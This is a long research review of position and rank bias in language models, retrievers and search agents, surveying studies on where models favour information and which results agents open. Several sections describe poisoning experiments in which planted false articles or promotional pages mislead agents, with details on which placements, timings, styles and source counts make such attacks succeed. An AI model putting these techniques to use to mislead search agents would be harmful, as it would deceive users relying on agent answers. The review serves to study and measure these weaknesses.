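Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property*, trained small language models from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, so every item was equally important, and the models learned to start from the beginning. Another was to recall only the last few items, and the models did best on those nearest the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled the two ends of the list best and the middle worst.

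The researchers also gave the whole-list task to T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, and T5 showed no preference for the beginning. So the early preference depended on both the task and the architecture, even though every position mattered equally in the task.

The clearest evidence that training text can determine which position a model favours comes from retrieval models. Many search tools use an embedding model to turn the query and each page into lists of numbers, then rank pages by how closely their numbers match the query's. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* that when the relevant part of a passage came late in it, performance fell by an average of 15.6% for embedding models and a related type that compares texts token by token.

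Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score fell from 90.8 when the relevant text was at the beginning to 73.7 when it was at the end. BM25, which only matches words, stayed between 88 and 91. Rerankers, which read the query and passage together, were also steady. One embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, did worse with relevant text at the beginning of longer passages, so not every embedding model favours the beginning.

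This bias concerns where the answer is within a page, not where the page is in a list. It affects ranking before the agent sees any results, so a page with the answer in its last paragraph may rank too low to reach the agent.

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested whether training causes position bias. They trained four versions of each of eight retrievers on questions about Wikipedia articles. One version learned from questions whose answers were always at the beginning of the article, one from answers in the middle, one from answers at the end, and one from an even mix. All eight retrievers favoured the part of the page where their training answers had been.

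Training on the even mix greatly reduced the bias. For the model BLOOM-560M, the score at the worst position was 54% below the best after training on early answers, but only 8% below after training on the mix. Four of the eight models were originally built to generate text. Before this training they slightly favoured later positions, but training on early answers reversed this preference.

Yu and colleagues point out that news reports put the main facts first, and that answers tend to come early in MS MARCO, a collection often used to train retrieval models. A model trained on such text learns from people's habit of putting important things first, not from their trust in search rankings.

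A language model could learn rank trust from text about rankings, such as advice to open the top result or "ten best" lists ordered by quality. It would then have inherited that trust from people. This is plausible because the web has plenty of such text, but the experiments with retrieval models don't test it.

Some models pick up position patterns from very little text. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* tested models on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct answer between options A and D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, differed by 15 points between the best and worst positions. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the difference to 57 points, perhaps because some letters were correct more often than others in the examples. The examples had little effect on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

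A model might also inherit people's trust in high-ranked results through human ratings, though this is conjecture. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If the raters trust high-ranked sources, they may prefer answers that agree with the top result, and the model may learn to produce such answers. But a rater who sees only the finished answer doesn't know which source ranked first, so the model could learn this trust only indirectly from such ratings.

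A simpler explanation is reinforcement learning with a search tool. Suppose the page with the answer is first in 60% of training searches and second in 20%, the snippets don't show which page has the answer, and the agent can open only one page. Opening the first result then earns a reward three times as often as opening the second. The agent would learn to open the first result, and might keep doing so when the order was random.

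Yu and colleagues explain their retrievers' bias similarly, saying that training rewards any feature that helps separate right results from wrong ones, including position. This is still conjecture for search agents. One could test it directly by training two copies of an agent, one with ranked results and the other with shuffled results, and then giving both a swap test.

If the copy trained on ranked results favoured the top more, it would have learned that rank is useful evidence. This would be rank trust learned from the search tool's performance rather than from people's behaviour. People might still have contributed indirectly if their clicks helped train the search tool.

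### When the model receives every passage in full

Much of the research on position bias uses models that receive pasted-in passages instead of searching.

The best-known example is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, showed this pattern clearly. Some models even had trouble with items in the middle when they only had to look up an exact match in a list.

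Models have not always shown the U-shape. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with information near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with information in the middle than at the beginning.

The effect is now much smaller in strong models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeated the 2023 design in October 2026, with 20 documents and 500 questions in each language. In English, accuracy at the best and worst of five positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Chance alone would usually produce a small difference.

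Results in other languages were less even. DeepSeek-V4's difference rose to 6.2 points in Arabic. When prompted to think step by step in the multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 had a difference of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. According to the paper, models that reason at length before answering show almost no position bias.

*MGAL* (2026) also found that position had little effect on a strong model. Its questions require two paragraphs from a long document. With one paragraph kept in place, GPT-5 scored 80.4% when the other was at the beginning, 78.9% when it was in the middle and 80.2% when it was at the end. GLM-4.5's scores varied more, at 72.1%, 64.4% and 66.9%.

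How much a model has trained on long texts may partly explain which positions it favours. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts made Hunyuan-A13B considerably better at using facts from the middle of a text. So even if a model's architecture creates a U-shaped bias towards the beginning and end, training can reduce it.

But a model that finds facts reliably can still fail when the task itself is in the middle of a long prompt. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a school mathematics problem from the end of a long prompt to the middle. When solved problems surrounded it in a prompt of 64,000 tokens, three of four newer models stayed within 6 points of their usual accuracy, while the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. When the surrounding problems were unsolved,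 all four lost between 16 and 56 points across the three prompt lengths tested.

Unsolved problems also make it less obvious which one the model should answer, so these losses don't measure only how well it reads the middle. In the five older models tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem when the task was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the task at the end of an 8,000-token prompt restored accuracy to within 4 points of normal for all nine models.

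### Why real search results weaken the effect

In the 2023 design, only one document is useful. Real search results also include passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model receives these passages alongside useful ones. They used three sets of factual questions and four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

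The study first measured how distracting each unhelpful passage was by giving a model the question and that passage alone, with an instruction not to respond if the passage lacked the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answered anyway. Passages with an effect above 0.8 were hard distractors, and those below 0.2 were weak ones.

With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B showed a shallow version of the familiar U-shape. Accuracy was 80.8% when the relevant passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last, next to the question. But hard distractors also had the most influence when they came first or last. With a hard distractor in last place, accuracy fell to between 71.5% and 73.2%, depending on where the relevant passage was.

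A good position helps whichever passage is in it, relevant or distracting. Search tools based on embeddings often put both kinds near the top, and more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. Better search tools found more relevant passages, but their distractors were also more harmful.

Cuconasu and colleagues then took the top five passages from a real search pipeline and arranged them in five ways. Two of the arrangements were based on the earlier test results for each position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

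| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Search order | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Reverse order | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Random order | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest-ranked passages where relevant text had helped most | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Highest-ranked passages where distractors had done least harm | 70.8% | 75.5% |

None of the arrangements differed significantly from random order for any of the four models. Moving the highest-ranked passages to the best positions helped when those passages were relevant and hurt when they were distracting, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

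This is good evidence that clever reordering does little to raise average accuracy, but order may still change individual answers. If a new order corrects 40 answers out of 500 and makes another 40 wrong, accuracy stays the same although 80 answers have changed. Those changes matter to someone trying to promote a false page and to the people who receive the answers.

The models also could not choose what they read, so the result may not apply to agents that choose what to open, as Xiao and Yu's full-text comparison suggested.

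### When the choice is between similar options

Choosing which search result to open from a list of short snippets is more like choosing between brief descriptions than finding a fact in a long text. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary tested this kind of choice in *Fragile Preferences* (2025). They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two job applicants from their CVs, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. They grouped the options into four levels of quality, compared options within the same level, and presented them in every order.

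The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the first colour in the top two quality levels and the second colour in the bottom two. The level at which the preference switched varied between models and tasks.

With three options, the models again favoured the first when all were good. When the options were poorer, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one. At its most predictable setting, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour when the options came from the second-lowest quality level.

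A position bias does little harm if the model uses position only to break ties. Yin and colleagues asked whether it could also make a model choose an option it would otherwise rank lower. They give the example of two options that a model values at 5 and 5.1. If coming first adds 0.2, the model chooses whichever option is first, so it seems to have no preference between them.

They then add random variation of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value. The better option now wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second. Its overall win rate of 62.5% reveals a preference that the position bias was hiding.

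Language models have a setting called temperature that adds this kind of randomness. At temperature 0, which makes a model almost always give its most likely answer, all three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every colour level. At temperature 1, the models showed a significant preference for one colour over the other in eight of the twelve combinations of model and level. In those cases, the order had led the models to choose the colour they otherwise chose less often.

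Yin and colleagues argue that these models aren't merely copying human habits, because the researchers know of no reports that people's preferred position changes with the quality of the options, or that people favour the middle in this way. This is some evidence that the models didn't simply inherit the bias from people, but giving people the same choices would be a stronger test. The models are also small and old by current standards.

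If the pattern does apply to search, an agent might favour the first result when all the snippets look good and a later one when they all look poor. An experiment that mixed both kinds of list could then show little position bias on average, even if order strongly affected the agent's choices in each kind.

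## Do search agents open the top results more often?

According to Zhou and colleagues, at least one search agent doesn't open the top results more often. They gave the open-source research agent Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions written by people. The agent searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and received ten results at a time, each with a 64-token snippet. They shuffled the results to separate rank from relevance, then counted how often the agent opened a result at each rank.

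If rank made no difference, each of the ten ranks would get 10% of the openings. The agent spread its openings fairly evenly. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues plotted human clicks from Craswell and Taylor's 2008 experiment, and those clicks fall much more heavily on the top ranks.

Part of this difference may come from how the results were ordered. The search engine in Craswell and Taylor's experiment probably didn't show users completely shuffled results. If better results still tended to be near the top, people would have clicked there more often even without position bias. But people also showed a stronger position bias than models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, where both chose songs from randomly ordered lists.

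### What an unopened result means

A person who doesn't click a result may never have seen it. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the even distribution of opened results across ranks that an agent, by contrast, has usually considered and rejected the results it doesn't open. If so, developers could train search tools on those results as examples of unhelpful documents, without correcting for position.

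The even distribution doesn't establish that the agent considered and rejected the results it didn't open. An agent that opened one of the ten results at random would produce the same distribution. Tongyi-DeepResearch writes a note before each step, so it probably doesn't choose at random, but it might notice one promising snippet and ignore the other nine. If that snippet is equally likely to be at any rank, the openings will still be evenly distributed.

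A small position bias would also be hard to see. Suppose that in 5% of lists all ten snippets look equally promising, and the agent opens the first result. In the other 95%, it opens the result with the most promising snippet, which is equally likely to be at any rank. The first result then gets 14.5% of the openings and every other result gets 9.5%. These shares look fairly even, although the agent opens the first result whenever there is a tie. This kind of bias would be easier to see in the Stellenbrook experiment, where two similar pages contradicted each other and nearly every choice was close.

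The agent might also have adapted to the shuffling. Its runs are long, and it could have stopped relying on rank after several searches in which the top result was irrelevant. It might rely on rank more when the search tool ranks results well. Looking only at the first search in each run would help to test this.

The distribution also covers only the lists from which the agent opened something. Zhou and colleagues report that the agent opened a result immediately after 23.0% of its searches in runs that ended in a correct answer, and after only 7.1% in runs that ended in a wrong answer. Usually it searched again instead. It may have rejected all ten results, learned enough from the snippets, or thought of a better query.

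Even a document the agent actually rejected could have been helpful, because each snippet was the first 64 tokens of the document rather than an extract chosen to match the query. If the answer was in the fifth paragraph, the snippet could look unpromising, and the agent might reasonably skip the document. Skipping such documents matters because the agent's accuracy rose with the number of documents it opened that contained evidence for the answer, and fell to zero when it opened no such documents.

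Zhou and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that the agent had no strong position bias. They trained a search tool to treat opened documents as helpful and unopened ones as unhelpful, and agents did better with it. But most results for a hard question are unhelpful, so most of the labels would be right even if the agent had a strong position bias. Suppose two of ten results are helpful, and the agent opens only the higher of the two, because of its rank. Eight of the nine unopened results are still correctly labelled unhelpful.

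### Results the agent went back to

*ITER* checks this more directly with the same agent. It kept 20,893 runs that ended in a correct answer and used a language model to judge which opened documents had helped. In 18,138 cases, or 26.7% of the useful openings, an earlier search had already returned the document but the agent had passed over it.

This comes to about 0.9 documents per run, which is a large share of the useful openings but a small share of the unopened documents. If these runs averaged about 12 searches, as the correct runs in Zhou and colleagues' data did, the agent saw roughly 120 new documents per run, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those it passed over proved useful later. The true share is probably higher, because the agent stops once it has an answer and never opens the rest.

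So unopened results are usually poor, but the exceptions include many of the most important documents. The search tool may also have increased the share of delayed openings. When documents it had already shown matched a new query, it listed their titles, which could have reminded the agent to open them.

*ITER* also reanalysed the 26,482 correct runs that Zhou and colleagues released, in which the search tool hadn't removed repeated results. On average, 54.9% of the documents the agent opened came up again in a later search, and 44.3% of these reappearances were at rank 1. From the eighth search onward, only 39% of results were new.

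An agent has little reason to reopen a page it has already read. If it skips the top result for this reason, a count of openings by rank will understate its preference for top results. Treating the skip as a rejection would also label a page the agent had found useful as unhelpful. Shuffling the results spreads already-read pages across the ranks, which corrects the bias in the count but not the mislabeling.

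### Evidence from other agents

Each of Li and Zhao's 540 questions had one scientific paper as its answer, so they could check how often an agent passed over the right result. Their agent used a model listed as gpt-5.6-luna and could request up to 200 results per search. When it wrote its own keyword queries, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions. For 277 of those, the agent never tried to look inside the paper and gave a wrong answer.

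In all 277 cases, the agent took at least one more step after seeing the paper, so it could have opened the paper. But 167 of the runs ended at a token or turn limit, and the agent might have opened the paper if it had continued.

The agent was also less likely to look inside the right paper if the paper first appeared further down the list.

| Rank where the right paper first appeared | Questions | Agent later tried to look inside it |
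|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 175 | 52.6% |
| 6–20 | 161 | 37.3% |
| 21–50 | 79 | 32.9% |
| 51–200 | 61 | 21.3% |

This resembles the human pattern, but Li and Zhao didn't shuffle the results, and they say the figures don't establish a causal effect of rank. A paper ranks high partly because its title and abstract match the query, and that match also makes it look more promising to the agent.

The distribution for Tongyi-DeepResearch also doesn't conflict with this table, because the distribution covers only ten ranks. An agent that treats those ten results alike might still neglect the hundredth.

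When Ye and colleagues moved the page about an invented product to different ranks, they also recorded how often GPT-5.1 opened it first. On one set of questions, the model opened the page first 31.2% of the time when it was at rank 1, 42.2% at rank 5 and 37.5% at rank 10. On another set, the figures were 49.6%, 61.2% and 59.5%.

The first set had only 64 questions, so chance could explain its differences. But rank 1 had the lowest figure in both sets, which makes it unlikely that GPT-5.1 strongly favours the top result in this kind of search.

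Other models may behave differently. Xiao and Yu report that in the Stellenbrook experiment, with the wrong page listed first, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a page supporting the right answer in 198 of 200 trials, while Claude Opus 5 did so in only 58. Li and Zhao's agent, by contrast with Luna, left many papers unopened. If both studies used the same model, which Li and Zhao couldn't confirm, how often it opens lower results may depend heavily on the task and the length of the list.

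### Do AI products cite Google's top results?

Commercial AI search products usually cite their sources, so researchers have compared these citations with Google's rankings. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues put 4,706 queries to Google and five AI search systems. On average, 53% of the websites that Google's AI Overviews drew on were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% from the top 100.

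In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 queries asking for rankings of consumer products and services, such as smartphones and airlines. They measured the overlap between the AI system's citations and Google's top ten by dividing the number of websites in both by the number in either.

| AI system | Average overlap with Google's top ten |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% |
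| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% |

This measure can understate the overlap. If Google's ten results come from ten different websites and an AI system cites four of those websites and no others, the overlap is 40%. If both lists have ten websites, an overlap of 15.2% means that they share between two and three websites.

Even allowing for this, the overlap is low. Position bias concerns the list a reader actually sees, and an AI system may never receive Google's list for the user's question, so the low overlap doesn't show that AI systems are little affected by rank.

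One reason is that AI products often use search engines other than Google. Amani and colleagues found that the search tools of four chatbot services returned very different websites. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources in the results for ChatGPT and Grok, but didn't appear in Claude's results. So a chatbot could always cite the first result in its own list without citing any of Google's top ten.

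AI systems also rewrite the question. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 15. The models also took search terms from earlier parts of the conversation.

Suppose a system turns one question into three queries and cites only the top result for each. Its citations depend entirely on rank, but their overlap with Google's top ten for the original question could still be zero.

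The overlap can also change for reasons unrelated to how a model treats rank. Chen and colleagues found that the overlap was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for most models when a question compared lesser-known brands. They attribute this to fewer websites covering those brands.

AI systems' sources also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months later, the two sets of pages behind the AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results.

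High overlap wouldn't prove position bias either, because Google and an AI system might both favour good pages. To measure position bias in citations, researchers need to get the list the model received and change its order.

### Popular websites and high-ranked results

Amani and colleagues had access to both the search results and the models' citations. They found that the cited pages tended to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. They measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of websites.

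Tranco ranks websites by popularity, so Wikipedia's Tranco rank is the same whether its page comes first or ninth in a list of search results. A model that cites Wikipedia wherever it appears has a preference for that source but no position bias. If search tools tend to put popular websites near the top, a model that favours well-known websites would cite many of the same pages as one that favours high-ranked results, and it would be hard to distinguish them using ordinary logs. Shuffling the results would separate the effect of popularity from the effect of position.

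Kirsten and colleagues also used Tranco, but they compared AI citations with Google's results, while Amani and colleagues compared citations with the results that each chatbot's own search tool had returned. Of the websites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited, compared with 85% for AI Overviews and 81% for GPT-4o with an optional search tool. These figures are compatible with this preference for popular websites, because a model can choose the most popular websites from its own search results and still cite less popular ones than Google shows, if its search tool returns less popular websites to begin with.

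## Does the order of results change what a search agent concludes?

An agent can open results throughout a list and still base its answer on whichever page came first. Three experiments published in 2026 bear on this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a false article at the top of the list made most answers wrong. In another, swapping two pages changed the answers of almost every model. In the third, moving false documents from the top of the list to the bottom made hardly any difference.

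### A false article in first place

Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and 587 questions about them. One question is about the maximum penalty, under a fictional law, for running an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles give the right figure, $2.5 million. In half of the runs, Shah and Ozgur put an article with the wrong figure, $8.7 million, at the top of the first results page.

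In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. The table shows how often four models answered correctly over ten runs of each question.

| Model | Without the false article | With it on top | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

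GPT-5 lost the most percentage points, but it also started with the most. Two smaller models got almost nothing right in either condition.

The agents could take up to 100 rounds of tool calls and were instructed to be sceptical and to compare sources. But GPT-5 averaged 6.6 calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it, so the contradiction led to almost no extra searching.

Reading more didn't always help either. In some runs on the penalty question, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million. The false article claimed that the $2.5 million figure came from an early draft of the law and cited an invented review as proof, which may have prepared GPT-5 to reject the other articles.

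Shah and Ozgur also gave 50 of the questions to people, who used the same search tool. The participants answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the right answers could be found. These results are only roughly comparable with the models' results. The participants knew that the world was fictional, and the same person seems to have answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

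Because the experimenters didn't try the false article lower down, we can't tell how much of GPT-5's 47-point fall came from the article's rank.

### Swapping two documents that disagree

Xiao and Yu's Stellenbrook experiment isolates the effect of order because it swapped the positions of only two pages, one naming Maren Morrow (the wrong answer) and one naming Ines Ashdown (the right answer). They tested ten models on 200 questions of this kind.

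The order effect in the table is how many percentage points more often a model gave the wrong name when a page supporting that name came first. The "full text" column shows results for the version without searching, where the prompt contained all five documents about the disputed fact. The last column covers trials where a page supporting the wrong name came first and the model opened a page supporting the right one.

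| Model | Order effect when searching | Order effect with full text | Declined to choose when searching | Wrong after opening a right page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% |
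| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 66% |

When the models searched, the effect was statistically clear for all of them except Fable 5, which returned too many empty answers. With the full text, it was clear only for Qwen3-Next.

The last column reflects how Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 differ. Opus 5 seems to go wrong in which pages it opens, while MiniMax usually opens a right page but often chooses the wrong name anyway. The published rates imply that MiniMax chose a name in 155 trials with the wrong page first, and that about 138 of those choices were wrong. With the right page first, about 6 of its 161 choices were wrong. So when MiniMax chose a name, it nearly always matched the page at the top.

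Even GLM-5, which has the smallest effect in the table, usually gave the top page's name when it gave one. With the wrong page first, it gave a name in only 17 of 198 trials, and at least 15 of those names were wrong. With the right page first, it gave a name in 27 trials, and at most two were wrong.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much order matters on real results pages. The documents were short, the snippets were revealing, and a model had only three tool calls, so it had little besides title and position for choosing between the two pages.

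### Moving false documents through a longer list

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion. One task was to explain how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the direction the molecule faces is unknown. In the documents for this task, they falsely claimed that the chemistry program Gaussian has a new setting that solves the problem.

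The researchers ran two agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They added up to three false documents to a list of search results, placing them at the top, at the bottom, or where their relevance to the query ranked them. They counted the agents' reports that endorsed the false conclusion, ignoring those that only mentioned it. When they added no false documents, no report endorsed it.

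The table gives the results of this test and of three others in which they changed something else.

| What the researchers varied | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Place in the list: top, spread out, bottom | 66.2%, 65.5%, 64.5% |
| Authority of the publisher: high, medium, low | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% |
| Style: research paper, blog, news article, social media post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% |
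| Timing: first search, during research, just before writing | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% |

The figure for each position in the list is an average over about 600 reports. If those reports were independent, the 1.7-point difference between the top and bottom positions would have a 95% interval of about −4 to +7 points. Position could therefore have had a small effect, but probably not one as large as Xiao and Yu found in most of their models.

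The timing test is also evidence against rank trust. In the "just before writing" condition, Zhu and colleagues added the false documents to the bottom of the last list the agent received, yet these documents produced by far the highest rate of false conclusions. An agent that met false documents in its first search could still find something later that contradicted them or crowded them out. WebThinker seems to have benefited from this more than DeerFlow. After early exposure, 28% of WebThinker's reports contained false conclusions, compared with 53% of DeerFlow's. After late exposure, both rates were above 80%.

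### Tool limits and what the agent has to open

The limit of three tool calls probably explains part of Xiao and Yu's result for some models. When they began to enforce it strictly, Opus 5's order effect rose from 7 points to 36, while MiniMax's hardly changed, from 45 to 44. This fits the models' different errors. Extra calls can help Opus 5 when it hasn't opened the right page, but they don't help MiniMax when it opens that page and still sides with the other one. A large budget doesn't guarantee careful checking either, as Shah and Ozgur found with agents that had 100 rounds of tool calls.

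Rank also has less chance to affect an agent's conclusion when the agent doesn't need to open any results. Zhu and colleagues wrote each snippet to state or imply the false conclusion, so an agent that read the whole list would see the claim wherever the document was ranked.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used a search tool that returned page text with the results where available. They inserted pages promoting a particular product or service and measured how often agents recommended it. With three such pages, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product or service about equally often whether the pages were at the top, middle or bottom of the list. The number of different sources mattered much more. In one type of attack, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source had little effect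 in another type of attack. They tested the effect of rank on only one model, and their full set had only 44 questions, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

When agents do have to open pages, they differ widely in which ones they choose. *Lazy Grounding*, a 2026 study, added documents that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one the agent had. Snippets from these documents appeared in the search results in all 100 runs with each model. Tongyi-DeepResearch opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2. On one set of questions, the added documents lowered Tongyi's accuracy by 17.3 points and Gemini's by 3.3.

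Yet Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily misled of the 13 models Chen and colleagues tested. It may be good at avoiding misleading pages but bad at rejecting text that the search tool returns directly. This explanation is tentative because the misleading documents also differed in kind.

### How evenly matched the evidence is

Order can affect a model's answers even when the model has all the evidence. It had almost no effect on wrong answers in the full-text version of Xiao and Yu's experiment, but it had a large effect in *MisleadQA* (2026), which gave models multiple-choice questions with two full passages, one correct and one false. The models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% of the time when the false passage did. The first passage was also closest to the question, so the effect may come from that closeness instead of from being first.

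The two results may differ because of how much evidence each side had. In the full-text Stellenbrook prompt, three documents supported Ashdown and two supported Morrow, so a model could get the right answer by counting. Each side had only one passage in *MisleadQA* and one document on the Stellenbrook results page, and order had a large effect in both. We would expect this pattern if models use order mainly to break ties.

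*MisleadQA* also tested a weaker kind of misleading passage. On its own, it led models to the wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% for the false passages. When it appeared with a correct passage, the order of the two passages changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.9 percentage points. So order seems to matter little when one passage is clearly more convincing.

Order may also have effects that don't show up as wrong answers. With the full text, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right name in 141 of 200 trials when a page supporting that name came first, and in 125 when a page supporting the wrong name came first. It hardly ever gave the wrong name in either case, but it declined to choose more often in the second. GLM-5 gave the right name 73 times in the first case and 60 times in the second. Both differences could be due to chance, but they could also mean that order affected how confident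 the models were.

The balance of evidence could also explain why rank had so little effect on Zhu and colleagues' agents. Real pages about catalysts don't mention a nonexistent Gaussian setting, so they don't contradict claims that it exists. If nothing on the list contradicts the false documents, moving them down doesn't put a competing answer above them. This explanation won't fit every task, because reliable sources directly contradicted some of the false conclusions, though the agents might not have found those sources.

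This seems the most promising explanation of why the swap test and the deep research experiment disagree, though nobody has tested it directly. Xiao and Yu varied the number of wrong documents in the collection from one to three, but the first page always had one right document and one wrong one. A better test would put two or three right documents on that page and see whether the order effect shrank.

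### Is first place special?

Zhu and colleagues compared only three broad placements, which could hide a difference between neighbouring ranks. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested every rank from 1 to 10. They took the text of ten real web pages, replaced the main brand in one with an invented brand, and asked models to recommend products based on the pages. The two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand 27% of the time when the altered page was at rank 1, and between 1% and 4% of the time when it was at ranks 2 to 10.

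The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The lower figures seem to be averages over six models, and the least vulnerable model recommended the invented brand only 2% of the time even with the page at rank 1. The researchers also altered whichever page was already at each rank, so the pages differed as well as their ranks. About half the pages at rank 1 were user-written, such as forum posts and blogs, compared with a quarter at rank 2. Perhaps an invented brand is more convincing in a forum post than in a shop listing.

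Luo and Chen avoid this problem in another test. They altered the top three pages, then rearranged all ten without further changes to the text, putting news media and brands' own sites first and user-written pages last. The share of answers recommending the invented brand fell from 50% to 42%. So order can affect a model's conclusions even when the model has the full text of every page.

But an advantage for first place doesn't explain why Zhu and colleagues found so little effect. Their "top" condition put a false document first, so a strong advantage should have shown up. The kind of task may matter more. Luo and Chen's models read ten pages once and listed five products, and a model could fill much of that list from the first page. A deep research agent combines many lists of results, so first place in one of them may have little effect on the final report.

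### Does searching make an agent easier to mislead?

Xiao and Yu suggest that order matters more when an agent searches than when it has all the evidence from the start. But agents that search aren't necessarily easier to mislead overall. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B both ways, using the same queries and web pages. With or without a prompt warning them to be careful, both models endorsed a fake brand less often when they searched than when they received the pages in full.

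The agents could search for better evidence, but few runs included a check after the agent had accepted a claim, and a check helped only if it found something that corrected the claim. Similarly, in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, GPT-5 did almost no extra searching when it encountered a false article.

### Are newer models less affected?

Shah and Ozgur tested older models than the other two experiments did, so some of the damage they found might not occur today. But Xiao and Yu's results don't suggest that the problem is disappearing. The order effect was about the same in Sonnet 5 as in Sonnet 4.6, and it was larger in GPT-5.6 Sol than in Luna, a smaller model from the same family.

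Comparing models across different experiments is risky, because the test can matter more than the model. In Chen and colleagues' main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the planted pages promoted. In Luo and Chen's test, it recommended the invented brand for half of the products when three altered pages were at the top. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily misled model in Chen and colleagues' study but the least easily misled in Luo and Chen's.

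No swap test of search results seems to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Era by Eon* (2026), which tested agents on questions about a company's internal records. On one question where the sources gave conflicting amounts, Claude Fable 5.1 found the right amount in all six runs, GPT-6 Astra in one of six, and the other models in none. This was a single question, and the test didn't vary the order of the sources. A model that can work out which source to believe needs to rely less on rank, but only a swap test would show whether Fable 5.1 ignores rank.

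## Do shopping agents favour products by their place in the list?

Online shops rank products much as search engines rank pages. Shopping also allows a more direct comparison between agents and people. The travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order and recorded which ones they looked at and booked. Researchers have since run similar experiments on shopping agents, which choose products for a user and may also buy them.

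### How rank affects people who book hotels

High-ranked products sell well partly because shops put the products customers are likely to want near the top. Expedia's random order removed this link, so Ursu (2016) could use the Expedia data to measure the effect of rank itself in *The Power of Rankings*, a dissertation that later became an article in *Marketing Science*. The article's data set had 9.9 million records, and Ursu kept 4.5 million after filtering out problems such as rooms priced at more than $19 million a night.

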